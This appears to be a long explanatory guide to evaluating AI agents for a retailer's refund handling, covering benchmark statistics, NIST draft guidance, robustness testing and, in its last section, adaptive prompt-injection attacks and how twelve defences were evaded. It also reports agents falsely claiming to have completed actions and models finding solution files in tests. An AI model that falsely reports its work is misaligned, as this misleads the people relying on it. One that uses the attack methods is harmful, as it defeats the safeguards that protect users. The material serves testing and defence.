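The table shows invented scores for two agents that the retailer might buy. Each score is the percentage of emails on which the agent made the right decision.

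| Task | Share of messages | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple returns | 50% | 97 | 88 |
| Questions about one order | 30% | 96 | 87 |
| Two orders in one email | 12% | 95 | 86 |
| Photographs | 7% | 94 | 85 |
| Forwarded delivery notices | 1% | 48 | 84 |
| **Plain average** | | **86** | **86** |
| **Average weighted by share** | | **95.8** | **87.2** |
| **Worst task** | | **48** | **84** |

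The agents tie on the plain average. HELM originally ranked models by mean win rate, the share of head-to-head comparisons that a model wins. A is far ahead by that measure because it wins four of the five tasks. The later Stanford suite uses average scores. Neither measure shows that A gets more than half of the forwarded notices wrong.

If only honest customers write in, A is the better buy because it makes about a third as many mistakes across the month's messages. But it scores 48 against a fraudster who sends only forwarded notices. Because the retailer has results for each task, it can also buy A and send every forwarded notice to a member of staff.

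The same point holds for spread in general. *Analysing Results from AI Benchmarks* (2018) compares made-up systems, three of which average 0.75. The first scores 0.75 on every task, the second scores 0.7 half the time and 0.8 the other half, and the third alternates between 0.6 and 0.9. The variance, which measures how far scores stray from their average, is nine times as large for the third system as for the second. A buyer who needs at least 0.7 on every task should reject the third.

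Averages can hide differences between groups of people as well as between tasks. In their *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026), the National Fair Housing Alliance (NFHA) and 17 other American organisations asked NIST to have evaluators report results separately for groups that civil rights law protects. They also wanted tests for disparate treatment, where a system gives different outputs for identical requests from members of different groups. The shop could test for this by sending the agent the same complaint under different customers' names and comparing the refunds.

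However, a worst-case score can be misleading, because the lowest of many scores is partly due to bad luck. If an agent is truly 90% accurate on each of 20 tasks, and each task has 50 items, its worst score will typically be about 82%. The retailer should retest the lowest-scoring task on new emails before rejecting the agent.

### Tests that measure the wrong thing

A benchmark may not fully measure the ability it is named for. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), by Andrew Bean and colleagues, is the largest review of this problem. A team of 29 experts examined 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences and found weaknesses in how their developers defined the ability, chose the tasks and scored the answers. Only 16% of the benchmarks came with statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty for comparing models. Without these, readers can't directly tell whether one model's lead over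 another is due to chance.

Bean and colleagues make eight recommendations. The first two are to define the phenomenon and to measure only that phenomenon. The shop's test would break the second if it required the agent to reply with the single word "REFUND", because an agent that made the right decision but explained it in a sentence would fail. The score would then combine the ability to judge refunds with the ability to follow a format. Other recommendations include choosing items that represent the task, analysing the errors, and arguing explicitly that the test supports the claim.

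The review shows how common these faults are in published benchmarks, but not how much the scores mislead buyers. A badly defined test can still rank models in a useful order. The faults are a stronger objection to claims about absolute ability, such as the claim that high exam scores show professional competence, an inference NIST warned about in 2024.

### Questions the model has already seen

Contamination is hard to prove from outside, because developers rarely publish their training data. Zhang, Da and colleagues at the company Scale AI tested for it indirectly in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024). They wrote about 1,200 new problems to match the style and difficulty of GSM8K, a public set of school arithmetic problems. A model that had learned arithmetic should do equally well on both sets, but some models did up to 8% worse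 on the new problems. Models more likely to reproduce the text of the old problems also tended to show a larger drop, as one would expect if they had partly memorised them. The strongest models of the time showed little sign of the effect.

A model with web access can find the answers during the test. In *2025 HF Comments on NIST TEVV RFI* (2025), Hugging Face, which hosts many public datasets, urged NIST to account for contamination and cited a study of search agents. The agents found the answers online for about 3% of the questions, and their accuracy on those questions fell by about 15% when the researchers blocked the source. The effect on the whole score is under half a percentage point, which matters only when two models have nearly equal scores. The share of questions affected could grow as more people post benchmark answers online.

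### Ceilings and faulty answer keys

A benchmark becomes saturated when the best models score so highly that it no longer separates them. MMLU, a multiple-choice test of 57 subjects from 2020, reached that point within about four years. In *MMLU-Pro* (2024), Wang, Ma and colleagues replaced many of its easier questions and raised the number of answer options from four to ten, and accuracy fell by 16 to 33 percentage points. Two OpenAI models that had been about one point apart on MMLU were about nine points apart on the new test.

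As models approach a perfect score, errors in the answer key start to matter more than the models' own mistakes. In *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024), Gema, Leang and colleagues rechecked 5,700 MMLU questions by hand and estimated that 6.5% of all questions in the test contained an error, such as a wrong answer in the key or more than one correct option. In their virology sample, 57% of questions had errors. If every error were a wrong answer in the key, someone who answered every question correctly would score about 93.5%, and a model could score higher only by matching some of the key's wrong answers.

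Faulty answer keys also distort measurements other than accuracy. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) reports tests of 14 models. On τ-bench, an agent that confidently solved a task could lose marks because the key was wrong, and so appear overconfident. On the tasks with verified answers alone, almost every agent scored better at predicting its own failures.

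Automated graders can also fail. The National Fair Housing Alliance (NFHA) tested whether several models steered potential buyers by race when recommending houses. The automated scoring missed invented facts and broken prompt templates, which people found by reading the raw output. NFHA also warned that a company may withdraw the model used as the grader, which breaks the test or forces a change of grader partway through a series. A retailer who wants to compare this year's scores with next year's should keep the original replies so that a new grader can mark both sets.

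### Reporting only the best result

Developers choose which scores to publish. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined Chatbot Arena, a popular ranking based on votes by people who compare two anonymous answers. It found that Meta had privately tested 27 versions of its models before releasing Llama 4. The ranking's rules allowed a developer to publish the score of whichever version did best.

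Selecting the best of many model versions inflates scores on fixed benchmarks as well as on Chatbot Arena, which has no fixed questions. Suppose a developer has 27 versions that would each answer 70% of questions correctly in the long run, and tests each on a separate random sample of 500 questions. Chance will typically move a score about two percentage points up or down. The highest score will average about 74%, so the developer can gain about four points without improving the model. The developer can remove this advantage by retesting the chosen version once on new questions.

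Researchers can do the same thing by accident by making many comparisons in one study. With 20 independent comparisons and no real differences, the chance of at least one "significant" result at the usual 5% level is 64%. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026), which studies how modality and web search affect models' answers, corrects its main comparisons with the Benjamini–Hochberg method to limit the expected share of false alarms among the findings. It labels its other analyses as exploratory. The network also recommends preregistration, in which evaluators write down and approve their plan before they start working on the model.

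### The steps in NIST's draft guidance

NIST's draft AI 800-2, *Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations of Language Models*, sets out a voluntary procedure that would catch many of these faults. NIST released it on 30 January 2026 and took comments until 31 March. It was apparently still a draft in early December, since the network's guidance linked to the draft version in July and NIST's updates include no final version.

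Smith (2026), in *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices*, and the researchers at Princeton describe the steps, which the retailer could follow like this:

1. **Define the objective.** Record what the score is for and what ability it should measure. Here, the score will help decide whether the agent may pay refunds without approval.
2. **Select the benchmarks.** Record what each one measures, and whether it measures the ability directly or only something related. Old emails from the shop are direct evidence, and a public test of reading comprehension is a proxy.
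3. **Design the protocol.** Weigh comparability between models, resemblance to real use and cost, and decide how hard to work at getting the best performance from each model.
4. **Run, track and debug the test.** Keep a record of the settings and results, and look for faults in the test and for cheating. Internet access needs a deliberate decision.
5. **Analyse the results.** Give a confidence interval or standard error with each score.
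6. **Share the details.** Consider publishing results for individual items as well as totals, and transcripts where possible.
7. **Limit the claims.** State which kinds of message the score covers.

According to Smith, NIST says that automated benchmarks work best for tasks that are structured, checkable and stable over time, and less well for tasks that are subjective, keep changing or involve a person at each step. They therefore suit simple refunds better than angry complaints, and the retailer should have people judge a sample of the complaints.

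The Princeton researchers welcomed the structure but objected that the draft concentrates on capability. An average counts a wrongly formatted reply, which does the shop little harm, the same as a deleted database, which could close it. They asked NIST to recommend repeated runs and reports of the worst outcomes and the severity of failures. When they read full transcripts from τ-bench, they found that wrong charges or refunds, the failure the retailer most wants to avoid, were the most common violation for every model. The final accuracy scores had not shown this. They also argued that 90% accuracy might suit an agent that drafts decisions for staff but could be inadequate for one that acts alone.

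The network builds on the draft with practical checks that the retailer could adopt at once. Evaluators should confirm that the supplier is serving the model properly. Companies that host the same model may compress it or limit how much text it can read, so evaluators should first run a few items and compare the results with published scores. They should also read transcripts, especially of failures. These may show that the model found a solution file left in the test environment, or said that it appeared to be in a test. A model that doesn't mention being tested may still be aware of it. The guidance does not cover how to interpret the results.

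### These questions, or questions like them

A score of 70% on 200 questions can be used to estimate both how well the model does on those 200 and how well it would do on all the questions of this kind that might have been written. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026, NIST AI 800-3) calls the first "benchmark accuracy" and the second "generalized accuracy". The best estimate is often about the same for both, but the uncertainty differs.

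For example, suppose a model answers each question in one half of the 200 correctly 95% of the time, and each question in the other half 45% of the time. Its benchmark accuracy is exactly 70%, but the score on a single run varies because of chance in the model's answers. More runs per question reduce this variation, but not the uncertainty from which questions the benchmark happens to include, which matters only for generalized accuracy. The table gives the 95% margin of error in percentage points.

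| Runs per question | Benchmark accuracy | Generalized accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | ±5.3 | ±6.4 |
| 10 | ±1.7 | ±3.9 |
| Unlimited | 0 | ±3.5 |

After ten runs, a rival with similar margins and a score of 74% is clearly better on these questions. Comparing only the two totals does not show whether it is better on questions of this kind in general. NIST's *New Report*, a summary of AI 800-3, notes that some pairs of real models differ in the same way. It adds that the usual formula, which divides the standard deviation of the scores by the square root of the number of questions, gives a valid margin for generalized accuracy but too wide a margin for benchmark accuracy.

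Keller and colleagues propose a generalized linear mixed model, a standard tool in other fields that AI evaluators seldom use. In a simple version, the probability p that a model answers a question correctly follows

log(p / (1 − p)) = a + b

Here a is the model's ability and b is how easy the question is. The analyst assumes that the values of b follow a bell curve and estimates its width from the results. A model with a = 0.85 has a success rate of 70% on a typical question (b = 0), 46% on a harder one (b = −1) and 86% on an easier one (b = 1). Averaging p over the bell curve gives the generalized accuracy.

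Keller and colleagues tried this on their 22 models and three benchmarks. When the assumptions fit the data, the mixed model gave nearly the same scores as simple averages, with narrower margins. It also provided information that is lost in an average. On GPQA-Diamond, the chemistry questions were hardest for the models, and the question writers' difficulty labels had little to do with how hard the questions were for the models. A retailer that labels its own emails "easy" and "hard" should therefore expect some labels not to match how hard the emails are for a model.

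A group of models averaged about 83% on each of two puzzle sets from BIG-Bench Hard, but their results varied in different ways. On the set about simple tables of data, results varied more from question to question but less when the models tried the same question again. On the set about logical fallacies, models were more likely to get the same question right on one run and wrong on the next. Failures concentrated on particular questions are easier to manage, because the tester can identify those questions and keep them away from the model.

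The mixed model cannot show whether the benchmark resembles anyone's real work. GPQA-Diamond was deliberately limited to questions that experts could answer and most other people could not, so its generalized accuracy refers to other questions that would pass the same filter. If the retailer draws its test emails at random from its own mailbox, "questions like these" has a much clearer meaning. In either case, a margin of error is better than none, and NIST still lists missing error bars among the problems with published benchmark results.

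### Blind tests at NIST

NIST runs the tests in its AI Technology Evaluation (AITE) itself to keep the questions secret. In the road map published at the launch in July, NIST (2026) invites two kinds of volunteers. Data providers supply an unpublished dataset and a task, and learn how leading models perform on it. Model providers submit a model and learn how it compares with others on the same data. NIST posts the scores, with measures of uncertainty, on a public leaderboard.

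The programme started with three tests and results from one model. All three tests require models that handle both pictures and text to analyse images, according to NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)*. They cover quantum dots (tiny semiconductor structures used in quantum research), genomics data, and events in public-safety video. NIST plans four phases of growth, with no fixed dates, and hopes to reach hundreds of tests. It warns in its *FAQs* that results on so few tasks should not be expected to carry over to new ones.

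A retailer could offer NIST a dataset of old emails with customers' details removed. In the early phases, however, NIST will choose data providers by how easy and valuable their tests would be to add, and a test based on one shop's refund policy may not rank highly.

Secrecy also makes a test's faults harder to find. Outsiders found the faults in MMLU's answer key because they could read the questions. In *How to build and maintain an agentic evaluation*, a guide from Hugging Face, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) argue for open tests because private data and code are harder for others to check or improve. A tester can get some of the benefits of both openness and secrecy by publishing the method and a sample of the questions while keeping the rest secret. The retailer can do much the same with its own emails, by giving suppliers a few hundred to practise on and holding back the ones it will use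 to decide the contract.

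## Repeating and varying the same task

A benchmark usually runs each item once, in one wording. The shop's customers will phrase the same complaint in hundreds of ways, and the agent may answer an identical email differently tomorrow. Testers can measure both effects without an attacker. They run the same task many times, or vary a detail that should not affect the decision, and measure how much the score changes.

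### Eight successes in a row

Suppose the agent handles a certain email correctly in 90% of runs, and the runs are independent. Over eight runs, the probability that it succeeds at least once, called pass@8, is almost 100% (1 − 0.1^8). The probability that it succeeds all eight times, called pass^8, is only 43% (0.9^8). If eight customers send that email, there is a 57% chance that at least one gets a wrong decision.

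The 43% applies to one email. It is usually too low for a whole test on which the agent averages 90%, because emails differ in difficulty. If the agent always gets nine emails in ten right and always fails the tenth, its pass^8 is also 90%. If it always gets half of the emails right and fails each of the others 20% of the time, its pass^8 is 58%. Runs can also fail together because of an outside problem, such as an overloaded server, so it helps to spread them over several days.

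*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tests how consistently current models answer repeated and varied questions. The Google team wrote 136 families of four closely related questions, such as counting the mugs in a picture, and ran each question six times on 18 models. They used the six answers to estimate pass^4, the chance that a model answers a question correctly four times in a row. The estimate is the share of the 15 possible sets of four answers that contain only correct ones. If five of the six answers are correct, this is 5/15, or 33%. Multiplying the estimates for the four questions in a family gives the estimated chance of 16 correct answers in a row.

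The top five models answered 96–98% of questions correctly on a single try, and on average they answered 85.8% of questions correctly in all 16 tries. If failures were independent, that second figure would have been between 52% and 72%, so the failures must cluster on particular questions. The benchmark includes only questions that at least one model on an earlier panel had failed, so the results probably overstate how often models fail ordinary easy questions. One person who tried the original questions got 90.8% right, a lower score than the best models.

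A tester may also want to know why results vary. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) separates two sources of variation for agents that operate a computer. One experiment removes the randomness in the model's choice of words and gives the agent a fixed plan. Another makes small visual changes to the screen that do not affect how anything works. If results still vary under the fixed plan, the retailer cannot eliminate the variation by turning down the model's randomness setting.

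### How to vary a task

Each kind of variation needs its own check that the task has stayed the same.

| Variation | What the tester changes | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Rewording | "Refund my order" becomes "I'd like my money back" | Ask whether a new reader would reach the same decision |
| Format | Date styles, capital letters, names of database fields | Convert back and compare the values |
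| Order of options | The position of the right answer in a multiple-choice question | Move the answer key with it |
| Irrelevant or long text | Holiday news, or ten old emails, above the request | Confirm that nothing added bears on the refund |
| Language | The email, the policy or the tool descriptions | Compare meanings, then run the same actions in both versions |
| Tool fault | The payment system returns an error | Confirm that the correct final state has not changed |
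| Changed data | The price or the purchase date | Work out the correct answer again |

The tester can report the drop as a difference or a ratio. If an agent's accuracy falls from 90% to 81%, the difference is nine percentage points and the ratio is 0.9. Both figures can hide changes that cancel out. If rewording 2,000 emails breaks 60 correct decisions and repairs 50 wrong ones, accuracy falls by only half a percentage point, although 110 customers get a different answer. Running the unchanged emails a second time shows how many decisions change without any rewording.

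### Rewording and its checks

In *The Wording Effect*, Thakur, An and colleagues (2026) counted the flips in each direction. The IBM researchers had a language model reword 500 problems from each of three benchmarks, about 20 times each on average. The rewordings changed the style, names, tone or structure. A second model discarded any version whose correct answer had changed, and a third graded the replies of eight fairly small open models.

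Phi-4, one of the eight models, scored 93.4% on the original school arithmetic problems. It got 38.2% of them right in every version and 99.2% right in at least one. One wrong answer in about 20 attempts is enough to exclude a problem from the 38.2%, so even a low error rate can produce a low score. A model that failed 5% of versions at random would get about 34% of problems right in all 21 versions.

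The results for single kinds of change are easier to interpret. The models lost 11.7% of their correct answers when extra white space was added, and 48.9% when a problem was broken into a string of smaller questions. The most damaging changes were largely the same across models. A retailer on a budget can use fewer rewordings, but one is too few because it exposed only 30% of the problems that flipped with the full set. Eight rewordings exposed 88%.

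No human checked whether the rewordings preserved the problems' meaning. In one example, Phi-4 replied that a reworded problem gave too little information, which would be correct if the rewording had dropped a number. Using a different model for checking and grading lowered the average share of problems with a lost answer from 45.9% to 36.2%, so the size of the effect depends partly on that choice. The models' ranking by fragility hardly changed.

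Kelly and colleagues manually audited 251 families of questions that people had found easy, and discarded 115 for ambiguity, faulty answers, grading problems or variants that had changed the task. Manual checking is impractical for a study like *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025), which used a model to paraphrase nearly 54,000 benchmark questions.

The scoring method can also create the variation between prompts that the tester is trying to measure. *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025) compared scoring by rigid answer-extraction rules with scoring by a language model. The standard deviation of one Gemma model's accuracy across prompts was 0.28 with the rules and 0.005 with the model grader. The paper concludes that much of the sensitivity in earlier studies came from the scoring. Scoring cannot explain all of it, because Thakur and colleagues still found large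 effects when they used a model as grader.

### Longer texts, impossible requests and new numbers

In the IBM study, the models lost more of their correct answers when a problem was made longer or shorter. They lost 19.6% when the length stayed about the same, 28.9% when the problem got shorter and 34.7% when it more than doubled in length. Doubling a four-line arithmetic problem is still a mild test, so a retailer whose customers reply below months of old correspondence should test whole threads, with the request at the top, in the middle and at the end.

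Harder variations can turn into different tasks. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) ran 4,473 altered tests on four older models, at five levels of severity. Accuracy declined gently over the first four levels and dropped sharply at the fifth. Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, scored 94% on unaltered items and 46% at the fifth level. That level contained questions with impossible premises, which a good answer would point out. Recognising false premises is useful for an agent that reads complaints, but failing to do so is weak evidence about whether the agent tolerates typing errors.

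Changing the data tests whether a model can repeat a procedure on new values. In *How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?* (2026), models predicted what short programs would do. GPT-5.2 was right 99.12% of the time on the original inputs and about 80% of the time on altered ones. It may have partly memorised the public test, or the new inputs may have been harder for it. Four other models did better on the altered inputs.

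### The same task in another language

A test for agents is harder to translate than a set of quiz questions and answers because the same product name may appear in the customer's message, the database, the tool's reply and the answer key. If the translator translates the name in two different ways, a correct action can count as a failure.

*BabelArena* (Kuang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) adapts 699 agent tasks into versions in 23 languages. Its software sorts the text into three groups: codes and dates that must stay identical, names that need one fixed translation throughout, and ordinary prose. Three models then perform the same actions in the original and translated versions and compare the results, and people review every discrepancy the models report. In a trial on 40 tasks in Chinese, 2.5% had broken references with this method, compared with 20% when each field was translated separately.

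All five models tested completed fewer tasks on average in low-resource languages (those with little training data, such as Lao and Tamil) than in high-resource languages such as English and Spanish. On one set of tasks, they also processed 1.7 to 2.1 times as much input text in the low-resource languages as in English, which would make them more expensive to use. Some of the gap in success may come from the translations, whose quality averaged 3.91 out of 5 for the low-resource languages, as scored by a model, and 4.28 for the high-resource ones.

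Checks that take less effort miss more errors. *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* (2026) required every number, date and flight code to reappear exactly in a Chinese version of an airline test. This catches a wrong flight but not a policy sentence in which "must" has become "may". For changes like that, the study relied on a single reading. *Actions Speak Louder than Words* (2026) traced an apparent language failure in one OpenAI model to a faulty rule for extracting text from its records.

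An agent's success depends on the language of its tools as well as the customer's. When *SEATauBench* (2026) gave agents tool descriptions in a mixture of five languages instead of English alone, average success fell from 0.68 to 0.55. Most of the drop came from adding the second language. A shop that sells abroad might therefore keep its internal tools in one language.

### Reliability and accuracy in 15 models

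Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, brought repetition and variation together. The Princeton team borrowed from aviation, nuclear power and other industries where failures kill people, and divided reliability into four dimensions with 12 metrics:

- Consistency is whether repeated runs give the same outcome, use similar actions in a similar order, and cost about the same.
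- Robustness is whether accuracy survives tool faults, format changes and rewording.
- Predictability is whether the agent's stated confidence matches its success rate and separates its successes from its failures.
- Safety is how often the agent breaks a rule, and how much harm results when it does.

The team tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026. The tasks were 165 questions from GAIA, which require web searches and work with files, and 26 airline customer-service tasks from τ-bench, whose other 24 airline tasks had errors. Each agent attempted each task five times. The team also tested the agents with five rewordings of each task that included realistic typos and abbreviations, with altered date formats and field names, and with simulated tool faults. Afterwards, each agent rated its confidence from 0 to 100.

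A task's outcome consistency is (2p − 1)², where p is the share of its five runs that succeed. Five successes or five failures score 1, four successes score 0.36, and three score 0.04. An earlier version of the formula scored every mixed result 0, an error that Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* explains and corrects. Each robustness score is accuracy under the changed conditions divided by normal accuracy, capped at 1. Overall reliability is the average of consistency, robustness and predictability. The team reports safety separately because an average could hide a rare disaster.

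Over about two years of releases, accuracy rose steadily but overall reliability improved only slightly. Reliability gains were moderate on τ-bench and close to zero on GAIA, where GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors. The newer models estimated their overall success rate better, but were not always better at predicting which tasks they would fail. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The agents differed more in how well they handled reworded instructions than in how well they handled format changes or faults. On the tracker, they kept between 76% and 96% of their accuracy when the instructions were reworded.

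The headline comparison of accuracy with reliability needs care. On the tracker, accuracy ranges from 17% to 80% and overall reliability from 0.69 to 0.87. Reliability starts higher and so has less room to rise, which partly explains its flatter line. Predictability also depends on accuracy, since an agent that always claims complete confidence gets a predictability score equal to its accuracy.

The figures for consistency alone are better evidence. The least accurate agent scores 0.72 and the most accurate 0.77, a small difference given the large gap in accuracy. High consistency isn't always good. The least accurate agent beats ten of the others on consistency of outcome, largely because it keeps failing. The airline test has only 26 tasks, so a single task changes accuracy on it by almost four points.

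Princeton University's comment asking NIST to recommend repeated runs drew on an earlier round of this work. NIST's draft treats the number of runs per question mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty. The researchers wanted evaluators to treat reliability as a separate aim and report the variation on each task alongside the average. They also wanted evaluators to report how scores change when tasks are reworded or faults occur, and to ask agents for their confidence, which the draft did not mention. An agent's confidence would be useful to the shop only if it were lower on the emails the agent gets wrong, because staff could then check those.

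### A refund that may have gone through

Tool faults did little harm in the Princeton study, partly because the faults were mild. The team set 20% of tool calls to fail, but according to its published outline of the code, the testing program retries each failed call up to three times, so the agent sees an error in only about 2% of calls. The program also does not carry out the failed action, so the agent can always safely try again.

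*Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (Lia and Dipta, 2026) tested 16 models in simulated apps where an action could return an error that did not reveal whether it had taken effect. The agent should check before trying again. With this fault, the average success rate fell from 69.5% to 56.6%. The rates for two of the newest models barely changed (Claude Fable 5.1 went from 96.6% to 96.2%, and GPT-6 Astra from 90.8% to 91.0%), but GPT-5.6 Sol fell from 92.5% to 79.1%.

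Agents mishandled the fault in about half of the runs, and in 41% of those an action took effect twice. For the retailer, that could mean refunding one parcel twice. The share of runs in which agents falsely claimed to have succeeded or to have taken an action also rose, from 27% to 40%, so the retailer should compare the agent's reports with the payment records.

Extra attempts do not always help when conditions change. Lia and Dipta combined the fault with three other hazards, including messages from people with no authority to change the task. They distinguish a loss of reliability, where the agent still succeeds on some attempts, from a loss of capability, where it fails on all of them. All 13 models that made four attempts lost more capability than reliability. With all four hazards present, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 44% of the tasks at least once in four attempts, compared with 93% on a single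 attempt without them.

### Variations that nobody tried

A perturbation test covers only the changes that its designers chose and that its tasks allow. Thakur and colleagues wrote rules for converting dates, times and units, but their benchmarks rarely contained any, so the rules went unused. Dates matter to a shop with a 30-day returns policy. A customer who writes "bought 03/04" may mean March or April, and an agent that passed every test of tone and spelling could still get the refund wrong. Reading a few hundred real complaints is a good way to find such cases, although it will not show what customers will write after the shop launches a new product.

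These tests are also a poor guide to how easily someone looking for a failure could find one. Rabanser and colleagues left attacks out of their study. If one rewording in 200 produces a wrong refund, a test with five random rewordings has about a 2.5% chance of finding it. A fraudster who sends random rewordings would need about 200 attempts on average, which a program can make in an afternoon. A fraudster who learns from the agent's replies may need far fewer.

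## Attacks that adapt to the system

Some fraudsters send random rewordings and learn nothing from the ones that fail, while more patient ones read each reply, guess which part made the agent refuse, and change it. Testers can imitate either kind, by replaying attacks that worked on earlier systems or by searching for a new attack on the defence they are testing.

A fixed list of attacks takes few resources to run and tests every system in the same way, but developers can also read the list and train a model to refuse everything on it. An attack success rate of zero then shows only that the model recognises those attacks. A fraudster who wants a refund from a particular shop has no reason to use them. Searching for attacks that work on the system being tested takes more resources and is harder to repeat, but it is closer to what the fraudster would do.

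### How an automated attacker works

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, describe a loop that most successful attacks share. In general terms, it goes like this:

1. A language model proposes several candidate texts, such as different versions of a fake delivery notice.
2. The program tries each one on the system and records the replies and actions.
3. It scores how close each attempt came to the attacker's goal.
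4. It keeps the most promising attempts, shows them to the language model along with what went wrong, and asks for better ones.

The loop ends when an attack succeeds or the program reaches its limit on attempts. Scoring is the difficult step because recording only success or failure gives the program nothing to build on until its first success. Testers therefore also give partial scores to attacks that nearly succeed. In one program built by Nasr and colleagues, a second language model rates each attempt from 1 to 10.

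Attack scores can be misleading. In one test, the attacking program raised its score by repeating a phrase many times. This exploited a known tendency of language models and provided no information about the defence, so the team checked its successful attacks by hand.

Other attackers follow the same loop of proposing, testing and revising, but with different tools. If testers can see a model's internal calculations, they can use a program to work out which words to change. They can also use reinforcement learning to improve an attacking model by training it on the results of its own attempts. Human red-teamers usually make fewer attempts but better guesses.

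### IBM's test of LLMON

IBM's October 2026 test of its LLMON models shows how much results can differ between a fixed benchmark and a broader attack. LLMON uses labels to separate instructions from data. IBM trained two small models to carry out only the instruction that a separate command points to. For example, a customer's email arrives as data, so the model should read any instruction in it but not follow it.

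Shbita, Hind and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Large Language Models with LLMON*, first ran two published benchmarks of indirect prompt injection. When instructions were hidden in ordinary text, attacks on the larger model succeeded 0.02% of the time, compared with 96.3% for a conventionally trained version. When they were hidden in the output of an agent's tools, the rates were 3.1% and 52.8%.

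IBM's security team then used ARES, a program that generates attacks, runs them and grades the results. It expanded 808 seed prompts from five collections into about 15,000 by applying eight attack strategies. These ranged from the simplest, asking outright, to the most advanced, a conversation of up to 20 turns in which one model wrote each new message in response to the last reply and another judged whether the attack had worked.

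| Attack on the larger model | Conventional training | LLMON |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions hidden in data | 99.3% | 20.2% |
| Direct request by the user | 90.8% | 67.3% |
| Conversation of up to 20 turns | 85.0% | 63.0% |

LLMON helped against every kind of attack. But instructions hidden in text succeeded about 20% of the time in the harness, compared with 0.02% on the benchmark. The rates in the other two rows are high because, as Shbita and colleagues had expected, when the attacker is the user, the harmful request arrives as a legitimate instruction, and labels cannot separate the two.

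The 15,000 prompts amount to far fewer independent trials, because each seed produced about 19 variants on average. Most of the harness is also a fixed list of prompts, and only the long conversations adapt to the model's replies. The strategies are general, so an attacker who studied LLMON's labels and designed attacks around them might succeed more often.

### Twelve defences

Nasr and colleagues, who came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other organisations, did study the defences they attacked. In October 2025 they reported results for 12, most of which had originally reported attack success rates near zero. The defences were of four kinds:

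- Prompting defences add wording around the input. Spotlighting marks the trusted text, Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text, and RPO adds a safety prompt that a program has optimised.
- Training defences (Circuit Breakers, StruQ and MetaSecAlign) teach the model to resist examples of attacks.
- Filters (Protect AI, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Google's Model Armor) are separate models that flag suspicious text.
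- Secret-knowledge defences rely on something the attacker is not supposed to know. Data Sentinel checks whether a model can still repeat a secret key after reading the text. MELON runs the agent again without the user's request, and raises the alarm if it takes the same action.

Nasr and colleagues attacked each defence with the method they thought most likely to work. Reinforcement learning attacks succeeded against RPO 98% of the time, and against Circuit Breakers and StruQ in every case tested. MetaSecAlign's developers had reported that a standard set of attacks succeeded 2% of the time, and a search program raised that rate to 96%. Data Sentinel's developers had reported that it missed almost no attacks. The team evaded it every time and made the model do the attacker's task with over 80% accuracy, about the same as with no defence.

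They tested the other seven with the same search program, allowing it up to 800 attempts on each of 80 scenarios from AgentDojo, a benchmark for agents that use tools. The table gives the percentage of scenarios in which the attack succeeded, and the last column shows how many ordinary tasks the agent still completed.

| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, fixed attack | Gemini 2.5 Pro, adaptive | GPT-5 Mini, adaptive | Ordinary tasks completed (Gemini) |
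|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 100 | 75 | 74 |
| Spotlighting | 28 | 99 | 47 | 75 |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21 | 95 | 69 | 73 |
| Protect AI | 15 | 90 | 81 | 39 |
| PromptGuard | 26 | 94 | 75 | 72 |
| PIGuard | 0 | 71 | 49 | 39 |
| Model Armor | 28 | 90 | 56 | 59 |
| MELON | 0 | 89 | 71 | 58 |

GPT-5 Mini has no column for the fixed attack because that attack never worked on it, with or without a defence. A tester who used only that attack would have given the undefended model a perfect score, but the search program broke it in three out of four scenarios.

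Nasr and colleagues' figures for GPT-5 Mini suggest that the prompting defence spotlighting did help, although they write that prompting defences offered no improvement over an undefended model. Spotlighting cut the attack success rate from 75% to 47%, which is too large a drop to put down to luck with 80 scenarios. It made the model harder to break within 800 attempts, but the team expects that a larger budget would raise the rate again. PIGuard resisted attacks best with Gemini, but it also cut the share of ordinary tasks completed from 74% to 39%.

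The attackers had advantages that a fraudster may lack. They were assumed to have ample computing power, and in attacks on filters, their search program had access to the filter's confidence score for each decision. Giving the program details of how the defence worked raised its success rate against MELON with a Llama model from 76% to 95%.

The team did not test designs in which an agent plans all its actions before it reads any untrusted text, because the attack would certainly have failed in most of the chosen scenarios. Such designs suit fewer tasks, since an agent often has to read untrusted text before it knows what to do. A shop's agent, for example, may first have to read an email.

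### People against programs

Nasr and colleagues also ran a contest with $20,000 in prizes. More than 500 people took part in 40 challenges, writing text for an agent to find in a tool's output and watching how the agent reacted. They beat every challenge, including with 265 successful attacks on Spotlighting, 178 on Prompt Sandwiching and 69 on MELON.

At least one person succeeded in each of the 29 scenarios that both people and the search program attempted, while the program succeeded in 69%. That comparison favours the people, because up to a few hundred of them attacked each scenario and the program had one run. Of the three contestants who tried all 29, the best succeeded in 75% and the other two did worse than the program. A good program therefore roughly matched a good contestant in 2025.

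Contest statistics also depend on the prizes. The organisers paid $200 for the shortest successful text in each challenge, which encouraged people to trim and resubmit attacks that already worked. This may be why some defences seemed to make attacks more successful. With Spotlighting switched on, for example, the share of submissions that succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Flash rose from 28.8% to 43.7%.

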